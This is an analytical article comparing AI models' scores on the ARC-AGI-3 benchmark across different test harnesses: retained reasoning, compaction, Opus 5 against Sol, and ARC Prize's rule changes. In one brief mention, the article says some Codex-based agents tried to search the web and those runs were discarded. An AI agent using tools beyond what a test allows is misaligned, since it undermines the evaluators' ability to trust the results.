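Private reasoning counts as output, so the drop in output tokens supports OpenAI's explanation that Sol no longer had to interpret each game from scratch on every turn. Lencevicius observed a similar effect in a separate memory test with GPT-6 Luna, a low-cost OpenAI model. Luna used about four times as many reasoning tokens when the harness could drop a fact the model needed later. Part of the drop in Sol's output tokens could also come from taking fewer actions, but OpenAI doesn't report tokens per action.

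Fewer output tokens do not necessarily mean a proportionally lower bill. With the previous response ID, OpenAI charges for the earlier conversation as input on every turn, and the July post gives neither input tokens nor total cost. Truncation can also raise the bill, because companies charge less for input that begins the same way as an earlier request, and deleting the oldest messages changes the beginning. In the test with Luna, truncation cost 2.9 to 4.0 times as much as keeping the full history, even though it used fewer tokens.

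The game in OpenAI's video, where Sol finished all six levels, appears to be CD82, in which the player turns a container and dips it in paint to recreate a picture shown at the top left. In ARC Prize's analysis of earlier models, Anthropic's Opus 4.7 failed at this game. It had identified the action that rotated the container by step 4 and had seen the painting action by step 6, but it never combined them into a plan. ARC Prize also found that 2 of 11 human testers couldn't get past level 2, while most of those who got past it finished the game. A player who discovers the rule and remembers it can therefore make quick progress.

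CD82 is a favourable example, though, because a weaker model could already solve the game with a sufficiently helpful harness. In *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026), OpenAI's older GPT-5.4 completed all six levels in seven of eight agent configurations.

According to OpenAI's post, retained reasoning made Sol think less per action and follow more coherent strategies, and compaction then raised the score further with fewer tokens. OpenAI did not publish a score for each setting alone, so it is unclear how many of the 25 points came from each. It also did not publish its harness code or the results of repeated runs, or say whether the prompt and action limits were the same as in the official harness.

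### An experiment that separates the parts

Lencevicius, who works at Microsoft, measured the parts separately in October 2026, but with Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash instead of Sol. The experiment started from ARC Prize's two current test conditions. The Standard harness works like the official harness in July, and the Provider Adapter harness works like OpenAI's.

Lencevicius placed two versions between the Standard harness and the Provider Adapter. Both summarised old turns but still discarded the reasoning. The first kept the Standard harness's invitation to write notes, and the second removed it. The Provider Adapter also lacks this invitation, so the step from the second version to the Provider Adapter adds only retained reasoning and the message format that comes with it.

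| Version | FT09 | SB26 | R11L | CD82 | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard harness | 18.11 | 5.44 | 6.45 | 6.94 | 9.24 |
| Compaction, with invitation to write notes | 100.00 | 100.00 | 11.21 | 41.11 | 63.08 |
| Compaction, without the invitation | 18.06 | 100.00 | 14.29 | 12.95 | 36.32 |
| Provider Adapter harness | 100.00 | 100.00 | 14.29 | 73.02 | 71.83 |

Replacing deletion with summaries raised the mean score from 9 to 63 points, although Gemini still couldn't see its earlier reasoning. This closed 86% of the gap between the two harnesses. Removing the invitation to write notes then lowered the score by 27 points, and adding retained reasoning raised it by 36. Notes and retained reasoning may partly replace each other, since either can preserve a rule the model has already worked out.

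Each entry in the table comes from one run, and Lencevicius describes the results as "not very" firm. The two intermediate versions and the Provider Adapter all scored 100 on SB26 and between 11 and 14 on R11L, so the differences between them come almost entirely from FT09 and CD82.

FT09 also shows how much a single run can affect the results. One run without the invitation to write notes had reached 71.43 when it ended because the model returned empty summaries. Lencevicius gave the model more room for summaries and replaced that run with a new one, which scored 18.06. Counting the earlier run instead would reduce the share of the gap due to retained reasoning from 57% to 35%. Two FT09 runs in the Standard harness scored 58.17 and 18.11.

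The choice of games also limits the result. Lencevicius fixed the selection rule in advance, but the rule admitted only games that were cheap enough to run and had a published gap of at least 20 points between the harnesses. The average gap of 63 points is therefore weak evidence of the gap on a typical game.

The experiment makes it plausible that compaction produced much of Sol's gain, which is a reason not to credit retained reasoning just because OpenAI's post discusses it first. But it doesn't show that Sol would have reached 38.3% with compaction and notes alone. Gemini may take better or worse notes than Sol, and its summaries came from a general request in the harness, whereas OpenAI used its own compaction feature. Lencevicius also didn't test retained reasoning with rolling truncation, so the experiment can't show what OpenAI's first setting does alone.

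In ARC Prize's published runs of Gemini on all 25 public games, the model finished 39 of the 47 early levels (1 and 2) it reached in the Standard harness, and 47 of 50 in the Provider Adapter, by Lencevicius's count. From level 4 onwards, it finished 15 of 26 and 63 of 75. The difference is larger in later levels, as one would expect if the Standard harness causes models to lose what they learned earlier. But a run stops at the first level the model can't finish, so these rates are partly another measure of how much further the Provider Adapter runs got.

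### Other tests of Sol on the public games

*VISTA* adds components to the official harness one at a time, with Sol at max effort throughout. Each row in this table includes the changes in the rows above it, except that the model stops receiving animation frames automatically once it can look them up itself.

| Change to the harness | Sol's score |
|---|---|
| None: official harness with text frames | 13.33% |
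| Images instead of text frames | 47.32% |
| Higher limits on actions and time | 51.66% |
| Continuous conversation with compaction | 65.82% |
| Two note files, with instructions for using them | 70.05% |
| A store of all past frames that Sol can inspect | 94.10% |
| Exact colour values of selected pixels | 99.00% |

The step closest to OpenAI's change, a continuous conversation with compaction, added 14 points. OpenAI's change added 25, but from a much lower starting score. Neither result separates the effect of compaction from the other effects of a continuous conversation.

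Images had a more surprising effect, raising Sol's score to 47.32% before the continuous conversation was added. That is nine points above the score OpenAI got with text frames and both settings. *VISTA* presents this as evidence that models benefit from seeing the games, but images also take up much less space, at about 308 tokens per frame compared with 4,000 for text. In the complete *VISTA* harness, text frames worked about as well as images, so Sol could evidently read them. Images may have helped partly because more of the game's history fit into the window, but this is uncertain because the paper doesn't explain how the 175,000-character limit applied to images.

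*VISTA* also calculates an Opus 5 score that was missing from the July comparison. Based on ARC Prize's results for individual public games, Opus 5 scored 40.68% in the official harness at high effort, slightly above Sol's 38.3% with both settings on.

Rodionov's experiments from September and October are a useful outside check on whether Sol could plausibly reach 38.3%. Four agents built on Codex each played all 25 public games with Sol at max effort. Two were general-purpose and differed in only one instruction. The third added a script that restarted a level after a loss, and the fourth organised Sol's work specifically for ARC-AGI-3.

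| Agent | Sol's mean score at max effort | Complete runs |
|---|---|---|
| General agent, told to continue until finished | 89.59% | 3 |
| General agent, told to stop and report when unsure | 90.96% | 3 |
| Second agent plus scripted restarts | 93.31% | 3 |
| Agent designed for ARC-AGI-3 | 97.85% | 2 |

Even the simplest agent, which had no strategy written for these games, scored more than twice as high as Sol in OpenAI's harness. The result did not depend on one lucky run. The last row has only two complete runs because Rodionov discarded any in which an agent had tried to search the web.

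But these agents had several advantages over OpenAI's harness. Sol could write and run programs, search saved copies of every frame and view the frames as images. Rodionov also allowed 1,500 actions per level, while ARC Prize stops a model at five times the human baseline. NVIDIA's NOOA agent, which scored 85.1% with Sol and finished 170 levels, also relied on programs. In 22 of the 25 games, NVIDIA's agents saved code that modelled the game. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* calls its comparison with the 13.3% only indicative because the test budgets differed.

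The outside results make 38.3% look modest for Sol, but they don't reproduce it, because none of these studies ran Sol with text frames, without tools, and with only OpenAI's two settings changed.

### A hidden ability or inadequate notes

The strongest evidence for OpenAI's view that the harness held Sol back is that Sol did far better on the same games without being told anything new about them. OpenAI also trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning available, so the official harness tested Sol under conditions that differed from its training. The comparison with human testers also supports OpenAI's view, because they had no notepad but didn't forget their thoughts after every move.

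ARC Prize reasonably responds, in its explanation of the two harnesses, that the Standard harness provides everything needed to solve each game and leaves the model to decide what to write down. It expects a future AGI, an AI with human-level general intelligence, to succeed this way. A model has a real weakness if it needs its private reasoning back because it left the important part out of its reply. Sol could write useful notes, as its solution to part of LP85 shows, and GPT-6 Astra later did far better than Sol without having its reasoning retained.

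The memory test by Lencevicius shows how serious this weakness can be. GPT-6 Luna played 200 short episodes in which it saw a fact once and needed it much later to choose among ten options. With the full history, it always chose correctly. With a truncated history, it was right 7.5% of the time, about as often as by guessing. Inviting it to write notes raised this only to 28.5%. Luna wrote the fact down in just 21.5% of episodes, but used it whenever it did. Luna is a small model and the episodes were artificial, so Sol may do better, but the official harness required the same skill for hundreds of moves.

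Rodionov found that Sol doesn't always use written information well either. The agents' instructions already explained when to restart a level, yet having a script decide instead raised Sol's average by about two points at max effort. The gain is small and comes from only three complete runs per agent, but it suggests that better memory would not fix every problem.

Both explanations are probably right. The official harness tests whether a model can learn a game and keep adequate notes while doing so. Sol's 13.3% is a fair result for the two skills together, but it greatly understates how well Sol learns a game when it keeps its earlier thinking. The 38.3% is a better estimate of that ability, although it depends on one company's unpublished code.

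ARC Prize or OpenAI could test how much of the difference comes from poor notes by running Sol in the official harness with one added instruction to repeat every important rule in each reply, because old messages will disappear. If the score rose close to 38.3%, Sol scored low mainly because it wasn't told to keep repeating its notes. If the score stayed near 13.3%, either Sol can't write adequate notes even when told to, or notes can't replace the reasoning and history that the harness removes.

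## Whether Claude Opus 5 was tested on equal terms

OpenAI's 38.3% for Sol and ARC Prize's 30.16% for Opus 5 came from tests run under unequal conditions, and the documented differences favoured Sol. Sol played at a higher reasoning effort, on games that were probably easier, with its earlier reasoning retained and old turns summarised. However, The Decoder reported a dispute over whether ARC Prize's official harness had worked better for Anthropic's model than for OpenAI's.

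### The conditions compared

| Condition | Opus 5 in ARC Prize's test | Sol in ARC Prize's test | Sol in OpenAI's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning from earlier turns | Probably discarded (disputed) | Discarded | Retained |
| Oldest messages | Deleted | Deleted | Summarised |
| Limit on the conversation | 175,000 characters | 175,000 characters | 175,000 tokens |
| Reasoning effort | High | Max | Max |
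| Cost | $20,700 | $25,100 | Not reported |
| Number of runs | One | One | Not reported |

The only clear difference between ARC Prize's two tests was reasoning effort, which favoured Sol. ARC Prize did not have time to test Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3 at its two settings above "high", extra-high and max. Each company also defines its own settings, so "high" at Anthropic may not mean the same amount of thinking as "high" at OpenAI.

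ARC Prize did run Opus 5 at both high and max effort on its older benchmarks. Opus 5 scored 97.5% at both settings on ARC-AGI-1, and 88.3% at high and 90.4% at max on ARC-AGI-2. Scores this close to 100% leave little room for improvement. Of the 120 public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, Opus 5 solved eight only at max and three only at high.

GPT-6 Astra is a better guide because ARC Prize tested it on ARC-AGI-3 at every level of effort. In the Standard harness, it scored 54.8% at high and 62.7% at max. If Opus 5 responds to effort similarly, it would have scored several points above its 30.16% at max. The harness mattered much more for Astra than effort did, though. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher with reasoning off in the Provider Adapter harness than at max effort in the Standard one.

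Cost doesn't explain Opus 5's lead in the official harness. Alberto put the cost of Sol's run at close to $20,000, less than the $25,100 in the table, but either figure is similar to the cost of Opus 5's run. Equal budgets also wouldn't guarantee equal effort. Astra's run in the Standard harness cost $40,705 at high effort and $26,098 at max, perhaps because a model that thinks harder on each turn needs fewer turns.

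### The dispute over the API

According to The Decoder, the dispute was over whether ARC Prize had used an older "OpenAI-style completions API" that lacked features Claude's API already offered. If so, Opus 5 might have kept its reasoning from turn to turn while Sol lost its own. The Decoder quotes the phrase without attributing it, so it is unclear who raised the point.

The phrase probably refers to Chat Completions, the older way for outside software to use OpenAI's models. In their July post for OpenAI, Bigio and Sanders call it "legacy" and advise developers to use the Responses API instead. They don't say that ARC Prize used Chat Completions or that Claude got better treatment. They say OpenAI had seen this problem before, when a low score on another public benchmark turned out to come from a generic harness that dropped reasoning.

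ARC Prize's guide to its benchmarking software does not establish whether Claude Opus 5 was tested on equal terms. The software connects separately to OpenAI, Anthropic and other providers, and each model has its own configuration, so it could send Claude something different from what it sends Sol. The guide mentions reasoning in the records that the software saves after each action, but a model can use that reasoning only if the software sends it back.

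| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The official harness discarded Sol's reasoning after each action | Documented by OpenAI, and consistent with ARC Prize's description of the Standard harness |
| ARC Prize reached Sol through Chat Completions | Suggested by The Decoder's report and OpenAI's advice, but confirmed by neither company nor ARC Prize |
| Claude's API offered features that this interface lacked | Reported by The Decoder as part of the dispute |
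| The harness let Opus 5 keep its reasoning | No published evidence |

Only the last claim would make ARC Prize's test unfair to OpenAI, and it doesn't follow from the others. Even if Claude's API offered a way to keep reasoning between actions, ARC Prize may not have used it. ARC Prize told The Decoder that its official scores use a standardised approach without provider-specific settings. In September it described the Standard harness as the same minimal interface for every company's models. Both descriptions imply that Opus 5, like Sol, lost its reasoning after each action. The July version of ARC Prize's code, or a log of what the harness sent to Claude on a later turn, would show whether it did.

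The behaviour of Anthropic's models is only weak evidence of whether they could see their earlier thinking. ARC Prize's June thread, *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, describes Opus 4.8 taking about 490 actions on the fourth level of one game, going through five theories that contradicted each other and repeating identical clicks. A model that can't see its earlier thinking might behave this way, but so might a confused model that can.

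Opus 5 may have coped better because of how it writes. For ARC Prize, another language model reviewed a transcript of Opus 5 playing AR25, a public game about mirror images. Anthropic's system card, the technical report published with Opus 5, summarises the review. Opus 5 worked out a simple equation for the reflections by level 2, extended it to two dimensions by level 8, and finished all eight levels in 294 actions. The reviewing model criticised its "repetitive narration", but in the official harness repetition keeps a rule in view, and an equation is short enough to restate on every turn.

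In ARC Prize's account, which Alberto quotes, Sol had a different weakness. It almost always worked out a game's main mechanics but failed later, when it had to combine what it had learned into a plan. Losing its reasoning could easily cause that failure. The same rule may therefore have lowered Sol's score more than Opus 5's, even if ARC Prize applied it equally to both.

### What the dispute changes

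If Opus 5 kept its reasoning, the test conditions could explain most of its lead in the official harness. On the public games, Opus 5 scored 40.68% in that harness and Sol scored 13.33%, a lead of 27 points. OpenAI's two settings raised Sol's score by 25 points, although nobody knows how much of that gain came from retained reasoning alone.

The dispute matters much less for OpenAI's new score, because Opus 5's 40.68% is already slightly above Sol's 38.3%. If the official harness discarded Opus 5's reasoning, Opus 5 matched Sol without either setting. If the harness kept the reasoning, Opus 5 had one of the two advantages but still played at lower effort and had its oldest messages deleted. Sol did not beat Opus 5 in either case, but the gap of about two points is too small to show that Opus 5 is better.

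### What a matched test would look like

A matched test would run Opus 5 on the 25 public games, retaining its reasoning and summarising long conversations, as OpenAI did with Sol. Both models would get the same text frames, prompt and action limits, and neither could run programs. Each would play at its maximum effort, ideally several times.

Anthropic's models may divide a grid into a different number of tokens than OpenAI's do, so the same token limit on memory could allow more turns for one model than for the other. Limiting both models to the same number of past frames would be fairer.

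Nobody appears to have published a test of Opus 5 on equal terms. ARC Prize's Provider Adapter harness comes close to the necessary set-up, and ARC Prize says its open-source testing software supports that harness. Running 25 games would cost about $9,400 at the per-game cost of Opus 5's official run. Better memory could lower that cost. On the games that Astra solved in both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens in the Provider Adapter than in the Standard harness.

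Opus 5 would most likely beat its own 40.68%, and therefore Sol's 38.3%, in a harness that retained reasoning and summarised old turns. Sol, Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash all improved in such harnesses. Opus 5 might gain less than they did if it already writes good notes, or if its reasoning was in fact retained in July.

*Prime Agent* (Karten, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) came close to such a comparison. It ran Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex on ARC-AGI-3 with matched prompts and settings. Both coding agents scored lower than in already published results, so the paper uses the published scores for comparison instead. Rodionov, by contrast, got about 90% with simple agents built on Codex. So even a company's own agent can give very different results depending on the instructions and limits it is given.

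### Opus 5 in other harnesses

Opus 5 has scored at or near 100% on the public games when other researchers gave it much more help than OpenAI gave Sol.

| Harness | Score | Opus 5's effort | Main aids | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA's AVO | 100.00% | Not named | Coding agent with lasting memory and a supervisor | 6,624 |
| *Memento 3* | 100.0% | Extra-high | A program that models each game | 7,518 |
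| *VISTA* | 100.00% | Extra-high | Notes and a searchable store of past images | 7,302 |
| Prime Agent | 95.5% (probably with Opus 5) | Not named | Python, lasting memory and helper agents | Not reported |

NVIDIA first used AVO to speed up software for its own chips. In one seven-day run, it explored more than 500 ideas. AVO keeps its memory between conversations, and a supervisor steps in when the main agent gets stuck or repeats itself. For ARC-AGI-3, NVIDIA connected AVO to the games and gave Opus 5 each frame as text. The system finished all 183 levels of the public set. NVIDIA doesn't say how many attempts it made.

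NVIDIA claims in its article's heading that AVO took Opus 5 from 30% to 100%. But the 30% comes from the semi-private games, so Opus 5's 40.68% on the public games is a better starting point. NVIDIA warns later in the article that the difference doesn't measure AVO's contribution, since the reasoning setting and much of the test set-up also changed.

Karten and colleagues report a rise from 30% to 95.5% with Prime Agent, an open-source harness from Prime Intellect. The 30% matches Opus 5's official score, although their abstract doesn't name the model. They label the 95.5% "Best@1", which appears to mean the best result among single attempts. Their discussion refers to the public set, so this comparison probably also mixes the two sets of games. They say the published scores put their result in context and don't isolate the harness's effect.

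Most of these systems let the model write and run programs, which changes the task more than OpenAI's settings do. Retained reasoning and compaction help a model remember what it has worked out, but it still has to plan every move in its own reasoning. With code, it can simulate the game, try thousands of move sequences in the simulation without any of them counting as actions, and then play only the best one.

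ARC Prize saw this when it tried Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness in which the model can run code. In TU93, a maze game with guards, Astra wrote a program to find routes, then one for combat and one for moving patrols. It used a fourth to check its predictions against what happened in the game. ARC Prize treats such results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, and notes that its human testers could not run code.

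Files also give a model a more exact memory than compaction does, because the model can look up details that a summary would have left out. In a harness from Strands Agents, a toolkit for building AI agents, a separate program logs the result of every move in a file. The model looks up the parts it needs and writes its next moves to another file, which the program checks and carries out.

*VISTA* is closer to OpenAI's test because its models don't write programs. Opus 5 ran through Claude Code and Sol through Codex, and when a conversation grew too long, the model wrote a summary and continued from there. But both models could search past frames and read exact colour values, and these two abilities accounted for nearly 30 points of Sol's score. The paper doesn't add the components one at a time for Opus 5, so it can't show how better memory alone would affect that model's score.

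With tools, Opus 5 needed 20% fewer actions than Sol in *VISTA* and 14% fewer in *Tycho*, although it played at extra-high effort and Sol at max. NVIDIA also tried Sol on some of the harder games, where Sol often reached a given level in less time but Opus 5 used fewer actions, which the benchmark rewards. These results suggest that Opus 5 is at least as good as Sol when both have plenty of help, but they don't show how far either would get with OpenAI's two settings alone.

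### Training on similar puzzles

The Decoder suspected that Opus 5 had practised on games similar to those in ARC-AGI-3, which can give a model an advantage even when test settings are equal. According to The Decoder, Anthropic could have paid people to label useful moves, failed attempts and recoveries in such games, then rewarded the model in training for exploring and discovering rules. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public, so such training was possible.

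Guanghan Ning's Witness results are the main reason for suspicion. Opus 5 scored 43.4 there, a statistical tie with Anthropic's Fable 5 and with Kimi K3, a Chinese model. But on ARC-AGI-3, Opus 5 scored 30.2%, well above the roughly 20% that ARC Prize gave for Anthropic's Fable-class models. On the Witness puzzle with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move, so it must have recognised the type of puzzle rather than learned the rules by experiment.

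Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize replied that a puzzle with familiar mechanics may not test novelty. A model could therefore recognise the puzzle and still have improved at reasoning. Kamradt said he would need detailed results from more unfamiliar games to judge how broad the gain was. Ning expected interactive puzzles to develop as coding tests had, where companies first trained for the best-known benchmark and their models then got better at a wider range of tasks as researchers added harder cases.

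The same suspicion applies to Sol, which OpenAI released more than three months after ARC Prize published the public games. Sol's official score was 18 times that of GPT-5.5, while Opus 5's was 20 times that of Opus 4.8. If a sudden jump is a sign of targeted training, both companies' models show it, though these multiples exaggerate the change because the earlier models scored so low.

Both companies have trained models on earlier ARC puzzles. In a statement quoted by Willison (2024), Chollet said that OpenAI had trained o3 on the public training set of ARC-AGI-1. In November 2025, Anthropic corrected its system card for Opus 4.5 to say that it had used puzzles from both the public training set and the public test set. The scores that Chollet and Anthropic reported came from semi-private puzzles. Training on public examples is common, and neither case shows what the companies did with ARC-AGI-3.

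Anthropic describes Opus 5's training data only in general terms, as a mix of internet text, public and private datasets, and material generated by other models. If either model was trained on similar games, its score would still count as a result on ARC-AGI-3, but as weaker evidence that the model can learn an entirely new kind of game.

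## Whether ARC Prize's rules allow the settings

ARC Prize's April 2026 rules kept harnesses made for ARC-AGI-3 off its official leaderboard, but didn't mention general API settings such as retained reasoning and compaction. After OpenAI's post, ARC Prize's co-founder François Chollet said such settings are acceptable, and in September ARC Prize began using them in a second test condition. OpenAI's 38.3% is still not an official score, because OpenAI ran the test itself on the public games.

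### The rule in July 2026

ARC Prize explained its rule in *ARC-AGI-3*. It wants the official leaderboard to help the public judge how close leading models are to human-level general intelligence, by which it means the ability to handle problems a system wasn't designed or trained for. It therefore tries to discount gains from preparing a system for this test.

A developer can prepare a system for the individual games by training it on the public set or building knowledge of those games into the harness. A developer can also prepare it for the genre by training it on similar synthetic games or writing strategies for such games into the harness. ARC Prize considers even hand-picking the tools a way to raise the score without making the model better at anything else. It objects that such a score partly measures the human work put into the harness, when it should measure the model.

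ARC Prize tests models through their makers' general-purpose APIs, with the same prompt for every model and no added tools. It compares this to testing a person who walks into its testing centre knowing nothing about the games. In its June thread on Opus 4.8, ARC Prize announced a new prompt that explicitly invites models to carry context forward. Sol and Opus 5 should both have received it, since their scores came out in July.

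The April rules give grounds both for and against allowing retained reasoning and compaction. Both settings run on OpenAI's servers, behind the API, and ARC Prize accepted whatever models did there, including using tools it couldn't see. It also expected the best general ideas from harness research to end up behind the API. Its example was chain-of-thought reasoning, which began as an outside technique for GPT-3 and later became part of OpenAI's o1. But ARC Prize wanted identical conditions so that it could compare models directly, and a setting that exists only in OpenAI's API gives OpenAI's models different conditions from the others.

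### The Duke test

ARC Prize justified the rule partly with an experiment. It hired researchers to build general harnesses around three public games, LS20, FT09 and VC33, and tested the harnesses on the full public set, which the researchers hadn't seen. A harness from Duke University raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of the game TR87 but left it at 0% on BP35.

ARC Prize concluded that text frames and the API don't hold models back, since a model with the right strategy solved a game using both. It also concluded that a harness's gains on games its developers know don't carry over to games they don't know.

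The 97.1% supports the conclusion about text frames. The conclusion about unfamiliar games is weaker, because neither TR87 nor BP35 was among the three games the researchers had worked with. The 97.1% therefore shows a harness succeeding on a game that was new to its developers.

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, where most results are self-reported, suggests that the Duke work carried over fairly well to other games. It lists a score of 50.2% on the public set for Read-Grep-Bash, the Duke researchers' agent, which searches its game logs and runs Python scripts on them. Even if the agent scored 100% on the three games its developers knew, it would still have averaged 43% on the other 22. This assumes that the agent is the harness ARC Prize tested, and that the researchers still knew only three games when they built it.

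ARC Prize created the community leaderboard for such work. In December, the agent's lead author, Alexis Fox, and co-authors won first place in the paper track of ARC Prize's 2026 competition, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

The same leaderboard has two entries from ARC Prize. Its "Human Intelligence Harness", which contains as much human knowledge as possible, scored 95.3%. OpenClaw, an agent harness that ARC Prize adapted to the games and gave memory and code execution, scored 5.2%. The leaderboard doesn't list the models used, and they may explain some of the difference, but memory and tools evidently don't guarantee a high score.

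The Duke test has little bearing on OpenAI's settings because they contain no strategies for any game. The website Noqta made this point in its coverage of the dispute, arguing that gains from tuning a harness to particular games don't generalise, but gains from keeping a model's memory presumably do.

### ARC Prize's response to OpenAI

ARC Prize first defended its score for Sol by pointing out that it tests every model the same way, without provider-specific settings. According to Noqta, it also held that a row on the main leaderboard should represent a model and its reasoning settings, not a complete coding agent such as Codex or Claude Code. These reasons explain why ARC Prize had not used OpenAI's settings, but they do not show whether it objected to them.

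Chollet then gave a more precise answer, which The Decoder added to its article. He ruled out harnesses that people build to solve the benchmark or that contain knowledge about its format. He accepted general-purpose API settings on two conditions, and both of OpenAI's settings meet them:

| Chollet's condition | Retained reasoning | Compaction |
|---|---|---|
| The company did not develop the setting for ARC-AGI-3 | Met: OpenAI trains its models this way and uses the setting in ChatGPT and Codex | Met: OpenAI uses it to continue long conversations in ChatGPT and Codex |
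| All API users can use it | Met: the Responses API does this by default for GPT-5.6 when a request includes the previous response's ID | Met: any developer can switch it on in the Responses API |

ARC Prize warned about hand-picked configurations in April, and OpenAI did choose the settings after studying Sol's failures on the benchmark. However, OpenAI already used both settings in its products.

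The rest of OpenAI's harness is harder to judge because the company hasn't published the code or the prompt. Chollet's ban on knowledge about the format can't be literal, since every harness has to be programmed to send a frame and recognise an action. A prompt with advice on how to play would be a clearer violation. OpenAI says it didn't tell its models how it would score them, and that each action returned only a text frame and the current level. These statements make such advice unlikely but don't rule it out.

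Chollet accepted the new settings but didn't call the old test unfair. He described "a lot of back and forth with OpenAI" about how to test its models, especially with compaction, and welcomed the company "starting to figure out the answer". His wording suggests that OpenAI hadn't known the best set-up either. The Decoder read his statement as an admission that ARC Prize's test had put OpenAI at a disadvantage, which goes further than what he said.

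Chollet did concede "a potential parity issue" when companies use different settings, but he considered the differences acceptable as long as companies clearly report the settings and the cost. OpenAI named its two settings, the reasoning effort and the memory limit, but gave no cost. By Chollet's standard, the settings were acceptable but OpenAI's reporting was incomplete.

In its current testing policy, ARC Prize similarly advises people who publish their own scores on public games to state which data they used, how they tested, and that ARC Prize hasn't verified the result. OpenAI named the public set and outlined its method, but didn't mention that the score was unverified.

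The community leaderboard accepts only reproducible submissions, and nobody outside OpenAI can rerun the unpublished harness behind the 38.3%. Nine of the leaderboard's entries, all from 29 July or earlier, score higher than that on the public games, though many of those systems write and run programs.

Reporting Sol's settings and cost also doesn't make its score comparable to Opus 5's, because readers still can't tell how Opus 5 would have done with equivalent features.

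### Testing models as deployed or through a shared interface

OpenAI and ARC Prize also disagree about what a benchmark should test. OpenAI wants people to test its models with the same settings it uses to train and deploy them. A Codex user can learn little about the product from a score measured without retained reasoning and compaction.

ARC Prize prefers a shared minimal interface, both to compare companies directly and because it believes that a future AGI should succeed under it.

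If each company brings its own memory features, the score also reflects the engineering around the model, so a company could raise its score by improving its summaries without changing the model. A shared interface gives every model the same conditions, but those conditions may suit one company's training better than another's.

ARC Prize's argument about AGI is a good reason to keep a test without these features. If a system can learn any skill a person can, it should also be able to learn to leave itself useful notes. But the argument doesn't help much in comparing Sol with Opus 5, since neither came close to solving the benchmark. When models are that far from solving it, their ranking on a shared interface may depend partly on how well they handle the interface.

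The better test depends on the reader's purpose. A developer choosing a model for a product needs the score with the provider's features, while a researcher studying how well a model organises its own learning with little help needs the score without them.

### The change in September

ARC Prize made the same distinction in September 2026, when it published results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Since then, it has reported Standard and Provider Adapter results separately. For Astra, the Provider Adapter harness used the same two features that OpenAI had switched on for Sol.

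ARC Prize tested Astra on the semi-private games at six levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Standard cost | Provider Adapter score | Provider Adapter cost | Difference in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 | 35.9 points |
| Extra-high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 | 39.1 points |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 | 45.1 points |
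| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 | 59.8 points |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 | 80.5 points |
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 | 61.5 points |

ARC Prize's main comparison, 62.7% against 99.9%, uses the best score from each harness, so it compares max effort with high effort. At equal effort, the scores differ by 36 to 81 points.

With the Provider Adapter, all six results are within about three points of each other, so reasoning effort hardly affected the score. The adapter also reduced the cost by 34% to 60%, depending on effort. Across the public and semi-private games, its runs were about 3.7 times as fast. Human testers were still much cheaper. Astra's 99.9% run cost about $340 per game, while ARC Prize paid people roughly $13 per game they attempted, plus a $5 bonus for each one they finished.

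With the adapter at max effort, Astra also took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 52% fewer per level on average.

Astra's notes may help explain how it reached 62.7% without its earlier reasoning. In the public game S5I5, it invented a shorthand for its plans, in which "Retract10 to2" meant shortening the mechanism with colour number 10 to a length of 2. It also recorded the coordinates of each control. Notes like these are short enough to repeat often.

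The Astra results support OpenAI's argument that the two features matter. ARC Prize ran the tests itself on unpublished games, and the features raised the score and lowered the cost at every level of effort. This makes OpenAI's reported gain for Sol more believable, even though it was measured on the public games with an unpublished harness.

But the official harness only partly explains Sol's low score. At max effort in the Standard harness, Astra scored eight times as high as Sol had at the same effort in July, and twice as high as Opus 5 had at high effort. A stronger model can evidently score much higher even without retained reasoning or compaction.

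The change came five weeks after public criticism from OpenAI, and an OpenAI model was the first to benefit, though other companies' models have since benefited too. ARC Prize accepts donations and API credits from AI companies, but it says in its policy that sponsors have no influence over what it tests, how it tests or when it publishes. A panel of outside academics reviews the policy but not individual results. No published evidence shows that money influenced the change.

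### The leaderboard since September

By late November 2026, five models had scored above 97% in ARC Prize's list of results. The list doesn't show which harness produced each score. Faisal's news report on the results ARC Prize released on 4 December gives some of the missing figures.

| Model | Score in ARC Prize's list | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 100.00% | 70.3% | 100% |
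| GPT-6 Astra | 99.95% | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.09% | Not reported | Probably the listed score |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.72% | 81.2% | Almost certainly the listed score |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 97.46% | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | 30.16% | No result |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | 7.78% | No result |

The listed scores match the published adapter results for the three models that have them. Fable 5.2's listed score is far above its Standard score, so it almost certainly comes from the adapter too. Nothing published confirms that Gemini 4 Carbon's listed score does.

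ARC Prize's list puts adapter scores next to July scores from the official harness. On a comparable basis, OpenAI went from 7.78% to 62.7% with GPT-6 Astra in less than two months, but a reader of the list might conclude that it reached 99.95%.

Which company is ahead also depends on the harness. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points in the Standard harness but trails it by two points in the list, where both scores probably come from the adapter. This resembles the July dispute, except that both models now have their own provider's features and play the same games.

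The reversal is some evidence that the official harness held OpenAI's models back more than Anthropic's. If so, part of Opus 5's 22-point lead over Sol in July came from the harness. But a two-point difference means little when both scores are close to 100%, and we can't infer from one pair of newer models how Sol and Opus 5 would have compared. The Standard harness is now more useful for ranking the best models, because their adapter scores are nearly identical.

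ARC Prize doesn't appear to have retested Sol or Opus 5 with an adapter, and still lists both with their July scores. The 96.37% it lists is for GPT-6.1 Sol, a newer model.

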